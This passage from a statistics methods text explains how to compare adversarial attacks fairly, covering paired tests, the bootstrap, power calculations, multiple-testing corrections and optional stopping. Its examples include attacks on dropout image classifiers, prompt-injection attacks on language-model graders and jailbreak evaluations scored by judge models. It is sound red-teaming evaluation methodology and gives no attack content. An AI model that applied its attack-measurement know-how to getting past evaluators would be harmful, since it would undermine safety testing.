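Suppose a researcher modifies the attack in the thousand-image example. The 600 certain successes and 200 certain failures stay the same, but the success probability of the 200 undecided images rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The expected success rate goes from 70% to 72%, a true gain of 2 percentage points. The standard test for comparing two percentages will usually miss this gain, but an image-by-image comparison with ten scorings will almost always detect it.

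### The same gain under different tests

Each test below computes z, the gain divided by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation the gain would have over many repeats of the experiment. If two attacks are equally good, z falls outside ±1.96 in 5% of experiments, and researchers usually call a difference beyond that threshold statistically significant. The z values given here are for average results, and z in real experiments varies around them by about 1 in either direction.

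The textbook test for two percentages assumes that each attack faced its own random sample of 1,000 images. With one scoring per image, it pools the two success rates into p̄ = 0.71 and computes:

standard error = √(p̄(1 − p̄) · 2/N) = √(0.71 × 0.29 × 0.002) = 0.0203

z = 0.02 / 0.0203 = 1.0

Most of this standard error is data noise, which allows for the chance that one attack got an easier sample than the other. But both attacks ran on the same images, so an easy sample raises both success rates and has little effect on the gain.

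McNemar's test makes use of this by counting only discordant images, those on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. On an undecided image, the new attack alone succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the old attack alone with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With 200 such images, the expected counts are b = 60 for the new attack and c = 40 for the old one. If the attacks were equally good, each discordant image would be a fair coin toss, and b − c would have a variance of b + c:

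z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √100 = 2.0

An exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in 100 tosses, which is 0.057. This is slightly above the 5% threshold, while the approximation gives a p-value slightly below it.

McNemar's test takes one result per attack for each image. With R scorings, the evaluator can instead compute dᵢ for each image, the share of scorings in which the new attack succeeded minus the share for the old one. The mean of the dᵢ is the gain, and its standard error is:

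standard error = √(variance of dᵢ across images / N)

With ten scorings, random draws give dᵢ a variance of (0.25 + 0.24)/10 = 0.049 on an undecided image and zero on the others, or 0.0098 on average. The true difference also varies, since it is 0.1 on undecided images and zero elsewhere, which adds 0.2 × 0.1² − 0.02² = 0.0016. The total is 0.0114:

standard error = √(0.0114 / 1,000) = 0.0034

z = 0.02 / 0.0034 = 5.9

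The 95% interval for the gain is 2.0 ± 0.7 points. In practice, an evaluator can take the variance of the 1,000 observed differences without knowing the components.

| Analysis | One scoring per image | Ten scorings per image |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | z = 1.0 | z = 1.1 |
| Paired | z = 2.0 | z = 5.9 |

Extra scorings do almost nothing for the unpaired analysis because they leave data noise untouched. Pairing removes most of the data noise, and the extra scorings then reduce what is left. The general rule for two success rates A and B is:

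Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the two attacks succeed on the same images. In the example with one scoring, the per-image variances are 0.21 and 0.20 and the covariance is 0.156, so the variance of the difference is only 0.10. If the two attacks' successes were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not change the variance.

Pairing results by input can change whether a difference is statistically significant. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the exact McNemar test to compare a new attack on deepfake detectors with 12 others. On one set of 713 images, the new attack succeeded on 44.3% and its closest rival on 39.6%. The new attack alone succeeded on 74 images and the rival alone on 40, which gives a p-value of 0.0019. An unpaired test of the same two percentages gives z = 1.8 and a p-value of 0.07.

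Korgialas and colleagues ran each attack with three seeds and took the majority result on each image, so that each image counts once. But a majority vote changes the quantity being measured. If an attack succeeds on an image with probability 0.6 per run, the majority result is a success with probability 0.648, while a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5. In the thousand-image example, the expected gain would grow from 2 points to 3. Averaging the three results keeps the expected gain at 2 points and gives a higher z, 3.4 compared with 3.0 for the vote.

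### Giving both attacks the same random draws

So far the two attacks have had separate random draws. The evaluator can also score both versions of an image under the same dropout masks. A mask that makes the network misclassify one version may well make it misclassify the other, and this shared luck cancels in the difference. If X and Y are the 0-or-1 results for one image and p and q are their success probabilities, then:

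Var(X − Y) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) − 2 · Cov(X, Y)

With separate draws, the covariance is zero and the variance for an undecided image is 0.49. In the best case, the new attack succeeds under every mask that lets the old one succeed. The covariance is then 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the variance falls to 0.09. The expected discordant counts become 20 and 0, and z for a single scoring rises from 2.0 to 4.5. With a lower correlation of 0.5 between the results, z would be 2.8.

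Sharing draws can also lower z. If the attacks tend to succeed under opposite masks, their covariance is negative, and in the worst case z drops to 1.5. Two small changes to the same picture will probably have a positive correlation, but the evaluator doesn't have to assume this, because McNemar's test and the paired standard error both account for whatever covariance the data contain.

The evaluator can give both attacks the same random draws by deriving each seed from the image number and the scoring number. Different images still need different masks, because both tests assume that images are independent. The seeds must also be ones that neither attack used during its search.

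In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) matched seeds in this way to compare safety instructions for a language model. They generated answers to the same 100 harmful prompts under each instruction, using the same five seeds, and based their intervals on the five differences, one per seed. With so few differences, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96. They note that these intervals cover repeated sampling on a fixed set of prompts, not new prompts.

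They also write that matching gives substantially lower variance than independent samples would. In a rough check using their published intervals for 32 candidate instructions, the variance of the matched differences in attack success averages about 70% of that expected from independent samples, so matching seems to have helped moderately. The estimate is loose because all 32 comparisons share the same few runs of the original instruction. A limited benefit would make sense for text, because once two answers differ by a word, the same random numbers start to select different words.

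### Resampling images and attack runs

The bootstrap estimates an interval by simulating repeats of the experiment from the data already collected:

1. Draw 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep the whole record of each drawn image, meaning every scoring under both attacks.
3. Compute the gain on this new set.
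4. Repeat the process 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the gains as the interval.

For the example with ten scorings, the bootstrap interval is about 1.3 to 2.7 points, the same as the formula gives. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities that have no simple standard error, such as the difference between two retry rates. Step 2 is essential because drawing separate images for each attack breaks the pairs and widens the interval to about ±3.5 points.

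Resampling images is enough when the attack's randomness is independent from image to image. When the randomness in one run affects every image, as with a single perturbation for the whole test set, the evaluator has to use a nested bootstrap, which resamples runs as well as images.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) compares prompt formats for language models that grade answers. For each format, Gros and Gleave ran the attack 18 times, with six seeds for each of three attacker models. Each run produced a single text, which they tested on 60 questions that the search hadn't used. Because each text was used on every question, they resampled both runs and questions. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew runs within each attacker model and then drew questions, using the same questions for both formats.

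In one comparison, the success rate was 43% for one format and 60% for the other. The standard deviation between runs was about 40 points for both, and the interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to +37.6 points. If Gros and Gleave had treated the 18 × 60 = 1,080 results for each format as independent, the interval would have been about ±4 points around the 17-point difference. The difference would have looked certain, although a new set of attack runs could easily have given a much smaller one.

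The nested bootstrap needs a reasonable number of runs. With n runs, the resampled variance between runs is on average (n − 1)/n of the true value, so with three runs it is a third too small. The results also apply only to the three attacker models tested, as Gros and Gleave point out.

### Counting scorings as if they were images

Treating repeated measurements of one thing as separate things is called pseudo-replication. With R = 10, the thousand-image example has 10,000 results for the old attack. The textbook formula for 10,000 independent results gives a 95% interval of 70% ± 0.9 points:

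1.96 × √(0.21 / 10,000) = 0.009

But there are still only 1,000 images. With ten scorings of each, the success rate has a standard deviation of 1.28 points, as calculated earlier, so the correct interval is ±2.5 points:

1.96 × 0.0128 = 0.025

In a paired comparison, the size of the error depends on how the gain is spread over the images. Pooling all 10,000 pairs of scorings in the example gives about 600 discordant pairs in favour of the new attack and 400 against it. McNemar's formula then gives z = 6.3. This is close to the correct 5.9 because every undecided image gained the same amount.

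Now suppose each attack's result on an image is the same in every scoring. The new attack succeeds on 60 images where the old one fails, the old one succeeds on 40 where the new one fails, and the attacks agree on the rest. Ten scorings again give 600 discordant pairs against 400, and pooling them again gives z = 6.3. The correct value is 2.0, because the extra scorings only repeat the same 100 results. The 2-point gain is certain on these 1,000 images, but it is much weaker evidence of a gain on other images.

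The safest approach is to reduce each image's results to one number before running any statistical test. For two attacks, that number is dᵢ, and the sample size is the number of images.

### Reading overlapping intervals as no difference

Many papers give each attack its own 95% interval and leave the reader to compare them. In the example, with ten scorings, the old attack's interval runs from 67.5% to 72.5% and the new one's from 69.5% to 74.5%. These intervals mostly overlap, although the paired test gives z = 5.9. Each interval includes the data noise that the two attacks share, so readers can learn little about the gain from the overlap.

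The overlap rule is too strict even for two independent samples. If both rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the rates differ by 3.9 standard errors. A test at the 5% level requires a difference of only 2.8 standard errors.

In the comparison by Korgialas and colleagues that gave a p-value of 0.0019, the two attacks' separate intervals overlapped, at 36.1% to 43.2% and 40.7% to 48.0%. Yet for a later test on 200 images from another collection, they infer from overlapping intervals that a gain of 3.5 points isn't significant. That conclusion may still be right, because McNemar's test would give z = 1.2 if the two attacks disagreed on about 16% of images, as before.

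elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, trained neural networks that detect intrusions on computer networks, some with dropout and some without. They took the heavy overlap of the 95% intervals as a sign that dropout is not a determining factor in robustness. In the paper's charts of activation functions, the intervals span results from different perturbation limits and numbers of input features. If the dropout intervals do too, they would be wide even if dropout had changed every network's result in the same direction. A better analysis would compare each network with its counterpart trained without dropout, under the same attack and limit.

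To show that two attacks are about equally good, the evaluator sets a margin in advance, such as 1 point, and checks that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. Gros and Gleave did this to check that their prompt formats didn't change the grading of ordinary answers. For two of their three tasks, the margin was 5 percentage points, and they required the 90% interval for the paired difference to stay within it. A wide interval fails this test even if it includes zero, because it's compatible with a large difference.

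### Testing many attacks

A 5% threshold allows one false alarm in 20 tests on average. If a researcher tests 20 useless variants of an attack independently, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. With m tests, it works like this:

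1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until the last one faces 0.05.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That result and all the later ones are not significant.

Here are five invented variants, each tested against the same old attack:

| Variant | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
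| A | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| B | 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| C | 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | No |
| D | 0.040 | Not reached | No |
| E | 0.300 | Not reached | No |

Without a correction, four variants would have passed. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01 would have kept only A. The five tests are related because they all use the old attack's results, but Holm's method still keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

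Korgialas and colleagues applied the correction to their 12 comparisons. Eleven p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰, so the remaining one, 0.0019, was tested last and only had to be below 0.05. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, applied it to 30 comparisons between a new attack and three others on ten combinations of model and dataset. They used between 1,000 and 9,368 images per combination and gave all the attacks the same random seed and, where possible, the same starting perturbation. All 30 differences were significant, and the largest corrected p-value was about 10⁻¹⁸. With so many images, a tiny p-value can accompany a gain too small to matter, so they sensibly emphasised the size of the gains and the paired intervals.

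Holm's method corrects only for the tests that the researcher counts. If the paper omitted 15 other variants that failed during development, m should have been 20, and even variant A would have missed its threshold of 0.0025. Choosing the variant on separate images avoids the problem because only one test remains.

### An attack built on dropout uncertainty

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, used Monte Carlo dropout in an attack that can change an image to raise the model's uncertainty as well as its loss. They measured uncertainty as the variance of each class probability over 50 passes, averaged over the classes. The idea is that a model is more likely to be wrong where its passes disagree. Their hybrid attack follows the gradients of both loss and uncertainty at each iteration.

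The attack that Tuna and colleagues tested had success rates 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher than those of the matching loss-based attack. They attacked only test images that the model had classified correctly. The paper doesn't report the number of images attacked, the number of runs, any intervals, or whether dropout was on when they scored the finished images.

Without the discordant counts, nobody outside the study can run McNemar's test, but the published rates do put a lower limit on its result. Every discordant image is a failure for exactly one of the attacks, so b + c can't exceed the two attacks' failures added together. On CIFAR-10, the attacks failed on 10.56% and 8.94% of the images, so at most 19.5% of the images can be discordant:

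z ≥ 0.0162 · N / √(0.195 · N) = 0.0367 · √N

The table gives this lower limit for two possible sample sizes. The first is the number of correctly classified images, which would be 9,905 for MNIST, 9,115 for FashionMNIST and 8,907 for CIFAR-10, based on the reported accuracies and test sets of 10,000 images. The second is 1,000 images.

| Dataset | Loss-based attack | Hybrid attack | Gain (points) | Lowest z, all correct images | Lowest z, 1,000 images |
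|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.56% | 85.14% | 2.58 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 82.96% | 90.13% | 7.17 | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.44% | 91.06% | 1.62 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

The FashionMNIST gain is significant at either sample size. The other two gains are significant if Tuna and colleagues attacked all the correctly classified images, but could be due to chance if they attacked only 1,000. These limits assume that each image was scored once and that the random draws are independent across images.

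The reported CIFAR-10 success rates limit the possible sample sizes. The paper's one-step loss-based attack has a reported success rate of 72.42%, which is impossible with exactly 8,907 images, since 6,450 successes would be 72.41% and 6,451 would be 72.43%. The smallest sample that can produce all six of the paper's CIFAR-10 rates is 1,980 images, for which the lowest possible z is 1.6, but many larger samples also fit. A single misprinted rate would invalidate this reasoning, and the paper has at least one inconsistency, a MNIST rate given as 82.59% in the abstract and 82.56% in the results.

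The missing information about dropout also matters because the hybrid attack and the loss-based attack in the table both stop as soon as the model misclassifies the image. If dropout was on during those checks, both could have stopped at a misclassification caused by random noise. If it was off, there was no prediction noise.

Even a very large z wouldn't show that uncertainty caused the gain, because the hybrid attack also used far more computation than the loss-based attack. It follows two gradients per iteration instead of one, and the uncertainty gradient alone takes 50 passes.

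An earlier preprint of the study shows why both attacks' success rates should come from the same experiment. On CIFAR-10, the loss-based attack succeeded 88.06% of the time in the preprint and 89.44% in the journal version, while the hybrid rose from 90.03% to 91.06%. The journal version doesn't explain these changes, so they can't be used to estimate the noise between runs. But the loss-based baseline moved by 1.38 points, almost as much as the hybrid's reported gain of 1.62. The gain is fairly stable when both rates come from the same version, at 1.97 points in the preprint and 1.62 in the journal. Mixing versions would give a gain of 0.59 points if the hybrid's rate came from the preprint, or 3.00 if it came from the journal.

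## Choosing the number of inputs, scorings and attack runs

With one scoring per image, the improved attack in the last example had an average z of 2.0, almost exactly the threshold for significance. Because z varies between experiments, about half of them would miss a real gain of 2 points. An evaluator can calculate this risk before the comparison and reduce it by attacking more images, scoring each one more often or repeating the attack.

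### Power and the smallest detectable gain

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real gain of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The smallest detectable gain is the true gain that would give a significant result in 80% of experiments.

A test at the 5% level detects a gain when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Estimates vary around the true gain, and 80% of them are higher than the true gain minus 0.84 standard errors. For the test to detect the gain 80% of the time, the true gain therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

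MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate smaller than the minimum detectable effect can still be significant, because any estimate above 1.96 standard errors passes the test. When power is low, though, significant estimates are usually too large. Suppose the true gain and the standard error are both 1 point. Only about 17% of experiments give a significant gain, and those estimates average 2.5 points.

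For a paired comparison, let d be the variance across images of the true difference in success probability. Let v be the prediction variance of the difference, which is the sum of the two attacks' prediction variances if they use separate random draws. Then:

Var(gain) = (d + v/R) / N

smallest detectable gain = 2.8 · √((d + v/R) / N)

For the thousand-image comparison, the previous section's figures give d = 0.0016 and v = 0.098.

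| Scorings per image (R) | d + v/R | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0996 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 0.0114 | 0.95 points |
| Unlimited | 0.0016 | 0.35 points |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for comparing two language models on a set of questions. In its example with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

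Solving for N gives the number of images needed to detect a chosen gain:

N = 7.85 · (d + v/R) / gain²

With the same d and v, detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 7,800 images scored once each, or about 900 scored ten times each.

Extra scorings help this much only because nearly all the noise in the example comes from the predictions. In the earlier case, the new attack won on 60 images and lost on 40, and every scoring of an image gave the same result. In that case d is 0.0996 and v is zero, so the smallest detectable gain is 2.8 points at any R. With one scoring per image, both cases produce the same kind of data, so the evaluator can't tell whether more scorings would help.

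Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that repeating only part of a coding test can be enough to estimate how much results vary between runs. With a limit of 1,100 outputs for 880 tasks, they run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. They use the disagreements within those 220 pairs to estimate how much results on the other tasks would vary. For the average score over a fixed set of planned runs, this design gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

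An evaluator can estimate d and v from a similar pilot, using the corrected formulas from the section on measuring noise. The pilot usually estimates v well enough, but d is harder to estimate. In the example, a pilot with 200 images and three scorings each would estimate d with a standard deviation of about 0.008, five times the true value of d, so the estimate could easily be negative. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work on search engines in which forecasts of a design's precision also depended heavily on the pilot sample. It's safer to plan for several plausible values of d than to rely on one estimate.

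### Adding attack runs

If the attack is itself random, its runs add a third source of variance. With M runs of each attack, and R scorings of the images from each run:

Var(gain) = (d + a/M + v/(MR)) / N

Here a is the attack-run variance per image, added up over the two attacks. In the earlier variant where the random start decided the outcome for 100 of the 1,000 images, each attack contributed 0.025, so a is 0.05. With d and v as before:

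| Attack runs (M) | Scorings per run (R) | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.2 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 2 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 points |

Three of these rows use ten scorings per image for each attack. Spreading those scorings over ten runs halves the smallest detectable gain but requires ten times as many attacks.

If each run produces a single perturbation for the whole test set, the variance has an extra term, b/M, where b is the between-run variance of the difference in overall success rates.

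The between-run term can be very large. When Gros and Gleave attacked language models that grade maths answers, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 1 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt format. It was lowest for a model that nearly every attack fooled. In the comparison described earlier, it was about 40 points for both formats. With 18 runs per format, the smallest detectable difference is therefore about 37 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly 250 runs per format, however many questions each run was tested on.

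### Dividing a fixed budget

More scorings per image leave less money for attacking images. Suppose that attacking one image with both attacks costs c₀, and that scoring both results once costs c₁. A budget B then pays for N = B/(c₀ + R·c₁) images. Putting this into the variance formula gives:

Var(gain) = (d + v/R)(c₀ + R·c₁) / B

= [d·c₀ + v·c₁ + d·c₁·R + v·c₀/R] / B

Only the last two terms depend on R. One grows with R and the other shrinks, and because their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal:

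R = √(v·c₀ / (d·c₁))

If attacking an image takes as much compute as scoring it once, the best R in the example is √(0.098/0.0016), or about 8. If attacking takes 100 times as much, the best R is about 78. The next table shows the second case, with a compute budget large enough for 1,000 images at ten scorings each.

| Scorings per image | Images the budget allows | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
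| 1 | 1,089 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |
| 30 | 846 | 0.67 points |
| 78 | 618 | 0.60 points |
| 300 | 275 | 0.74 points |

The smallest detectable gain changes little near the best number of scorings, so a rough estimate of d is enough. At 30 scorings, the smallest detectable gain is only 12% larger than at 78.

The compute for an attack run (c₀) and for a scoring (c₁) is easy to estimate in passes through the network. If a gradient takes about as much compute as two passes, an attack with 20 steps and ten gradient samples per step takes 400 passes per image. With T = 100, one scoring takes 100 passes, so c₀ is four times c₁ and the best R is about 16. For the strongest attacks on diffusion purification, with 200 steps and 20 samples per step, c₀/c₁ at T = 100 would be 80 and the best R about 70.

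In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derived the same rule for a single score and found that repetition helped much less. They ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%.

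The same pattern holds in the thousand-image example when measuring one attack. With d = 0.16 and v = 0.05, unlimited scorings narrow the interval by 13%, and the best R at a cost ratio of 100 is about 6. For comparing two attacks, the best R is 78 because pairing has already removed most of the data noise. An evaluator who plans a comparison using the noise figures for a single success rate will therefore score each image too few times.

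With attack-run noise, the best R is lower. If each attack runs once per image, a joins d in the formula:

R = √(v·c₀ / ((d + a)·c₁))

With a = 0.05 and a cost ratio of 100, R falls from 78 to about 14. The rest of the budget is best spent on new images, because attacking a new image uses as much of it as attacking an old one again and reduces all three kinds of noise.

Repeating the attack on the same images makes sense when the evaluator has no more images, when new ones are expensive to collect and label, or when each run's randomness affects the whole test set. If the claim concerns only these images, d no longer matters, and the evaluator should spend the whole budget on runs and scorings. If the claim extends to other images, more scorings are a poor use of the budget once v/R is well below d + a.

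### Measured noise levels

Wang's measurements on language models show how large these variances are in practice. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models with about 50% accuracy, Wang gives the difference needed for significance at the 5% level. The last column multiplies these thresholds by 2.8/1.96 to give the difference needed for 80% power.

| Analysis | Standard error | Needed for significance | Detectable with 80% power |
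|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% | About 16% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% | About 11% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% | About 11% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% | About 3–6% |

Pairing and averaging each reduce the threshold by about a quarter, but together they reduce it by a factor of three to five.

Wang's second case compares two training runs that started from the same model and were tested repeatedly during training on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. In the paired difference, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 predictions per task would make the two equal and cut the total standard error to √2/6, or 0.24, of the prediction noise in a single test. With one prediction per task, z was 1.7. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of each model) raised it to 3.5,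 close to the 3.6 expected from the planning formula.

In Wang's training runs, the ratio of data noise to prediction noise is one to six, close to the ratio of about one to eight in the thousand-image comparison. When attacking and scoring take the same amount of compute, the best R is √(v/d), the prediction noise divided by the data noise. For Wang's training runs, that would be six.

The formulas also apply to image classifiers, but there is little reason to expect the same ratios, because all of Wang's data come from language models answering questions with right and wrong answers. For a dropout classifier, v depends strongly on T. If the attacked rows in Däubener and Fischer's results came from 1,000 images, as seems plausible, the network with 60% dropout had a prediction variance of about 0.049 per image at T = 1 and 0.004 at T = 100. For two such attacks, v would fall from about 0.098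 to 0.008, and extra scorings would help much less.

The value of d depends on how similar the attacks are. Two versions of PGD will probably succeed on many of the same images, which keeps d small. An attack that uses a different kind of search may succeed on different images and give a large d even if the overall gain is zero.

Wang also offers a shortcut for tests with one prediction per question, which is to estimate the standard error of a difference by that of a single score, since the two are often close. In the thousand-image example, this gives 1.45 points instead of the correct 1.0, because the shortcut assumes a spread of success probabilities typical of language models, with more undecided cases than the example has.

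### Why more passes are no substitute

Raising T, the number of passes averaged into each prediction, is an inefficient way to reduce prediction noise. Under the T^(−1/4) rule, ten times as many passes reduce the noise by only 44%, compared with 68% for ten times as many scorings. Raising T also changes the model being measured.

Miller warns against the same mistake with language models, whose "temperature" controls how randomly they choose words. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. The variance per question is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of questions (data noise) and 1/6 from the random answers (prediction noise). Averaging many answers per question removes the 1/6. Setting the temperature to zero also removes the prediction noise, but it makes the model always give its likelier answer, which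 rounds every probability to 0 or 1. This raises the data noise to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged and averaging can't reduce it.

Wang observed this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but their total was similar at both temperatures. Raising T also pushes success probabilities toward 0 or 1, so some of the prediction noise will probably turn into data noise.

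Majority voting can also change the size of the gain. In one of Wang's examples, one model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. With a majority vote over enough answers, both approach 100%, and the 30-point difference disappears. Of the noise-reduction methods Wang considers, only averaging the scores and fixing the random seed preserve the expected score.

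### When the attack never succeeds

The usual error bar, √(p̄(1 − p̄)/N), is zero if the attack never succeeds. But a run of failures doesn't prove that success is impossible. If each of n independent trials has a success probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is the "rule of three". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and applies it to attempts to make language models produce harmful output. Ruling out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Zero successes in 520 trials, the size of a widely used set of harmful prompts, leaves an upper limit of 0.57%.

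These limits apply to a single try, and an attacker who can retry may do much better.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated scorings of one image are not independent tests of the attack on other images. Suppose the attack always works on 1% of images and never on the rest. An evaluator who scores 30 images ten times each has 300 results, but has a 74% chance of including none of the vulnerable images. With 300 images scored once each, that chance is 5%. Kaur gives the standard correction for such grouping:

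effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten results per group and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 results are worth about 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, since the correction was designed for variances and not for the probability of seeing no successes.

Scoring one image 299 times helps estimate only that image's success probability, which is probably below 1% if every scoring fails. By the same calculation, an image that fools the model ten times out of ten could still fail up to 26% of the time.

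A plan that requires zero successes can also fail by chance. If the true rate is 0.1%, an evaluator who runs 299 trials has a 26% chance of seeing at least one success, and then can't rule out a rate of 1%. A plan that allows one success needs 473 trials to rule out that rate.

Comparing two rare rates takes far more data than bounding one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,670 unpaired trials per system. So 299 trials may be enough to show that an attack rarely works, but not to show which of two such attacks is better.

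### Adding runs until the result is significant

Suppose a comparison of two attacks gives a p-value of 0.08, and the researcher keeps adding 200 images and retesting until the p-value drops below 0.05. This makes a false positive more likely. Even if the attacks are equally good, the measured gain fluctuates as images are added, and each test is another chance for it to appear significant. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often see this practice as a legitimate way to increase power.

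Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the resulting error rates for trials whose data are analysed at regular intervals. The last column gives the stricter threshold that brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive at p < 0.05 | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
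| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

With 100 tests, the chance of a false positive is 37%, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops. The corrected thresholds work only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Pocock applied them to a lymphoma trial as if its organisers had planned five analyses. The last analysis gave a p-value below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold of 0.0158, and he called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

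Holm's correction from the previous section accounts for testing several attacks, but not for repeated tests of one attack that the researcher leaves out of the count. These uncounted tests raise the false positive rate most when the researcher adds images or attack runs between them. Adding only scorings of the same images raises it less once v/R is small, because further scorings then barely change the estimate.

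Stopping as soon as a result looks favourable also causes false positives in AI evaluation. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated a leaderboard for poker-playing agents in which no agent had a real advantage. Repeatedly checking an ordinary 95% interval and stopping at the first favourable result gave a 61% false positive rate.

They recommend confidence sequences, a series of intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true value with 95% probability. The researcher can then check the data after every result and stop at any time. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In the approximate version that Li and colleagues use, the interval extends at least about 3.0 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval.

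*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes how tests that allow continuous checking can also work like betting. An evaluator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and scores each image once under both attacks. Whenever the results differ, the evaluator bets a fixed share of the capital on the new attack having succeeded. If the attacks are equally good, these bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 at any point is therefore significant at the 5% level.

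In the thousand-image comparison, the new attack wins on 60% of the images where the results differ. Betting 20% of the capital on the new attack each time would grow the capital to 20 times its starting amount after about 150 such images on average, or roughly 1,500 images in total.

This kind of test saves the most work when some comparisons are easy. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applied a related method to the recorded answers of 395 language models. The method needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation to decide whether each model belonged in the top three, because most models were far from the cutoff.

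For most comparisons of two attacks, a fixed plan is simpler. Before seeing results from the main test, the evaluator writes down the images, the numbers of attack runs and scorings, the value of T, the definition of success, the statistical test and the smallest gain worth detecting. The pilot should use separate images, so that a lucky pilot result can't become part of the evidence. If the main test is inconclusive, the evaluator can report the interval and plan a larger test on new images, again fixing its size in advance.

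## Language models that sample their answers, and judges that err

Evaluators can check an image classifier's prediction against a label, but they have to read a language model's answer to know whether an attack worked. Tests of jailbreaks, which try to get a model to comply with a harmful request, produce far more answers than people can read, so researchers usually have a second model, the judge, decide whether each answer is harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and additional scoring doesn't average them out.

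Apart from the judge, most of the method carries over. The model's random choice of each token (a word or part of a word) plays the part of the dropout masks:

| Classifier with Monte Carlo dropout | Language model |
|---|---|
| Attacked image | Attacked prompt |
| Random dropout masks | Random choice of each token |
| One scoring: average T passes and check the class | One scoring: generate one answer and judge it |
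| Correct label | Judge's verdict |

R is the number of answers per prompt, and pᵢ is the chance that the judge flags an answer to prompt i as harmful. If the judge also samples its verdicts, its randomness is part of the prediction noise. Only T has no counterpart, because a chatbot doesn't normally average several answers before replying.

### Small sets of prompts

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that commonly used safety datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. For an unpaired comparison of two such attacks, the smallest detectable difference is about 16 percentage points.

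They add that randomly sampling the answers makes the real uncertainty larger, but the usual interval already includes this prediction noise when there is one answer per prompt. Their other reason is sound. The prompts in a dataset may differ from the ones the evaluator cares about, and no interval calculated from the dataset accounts for that.

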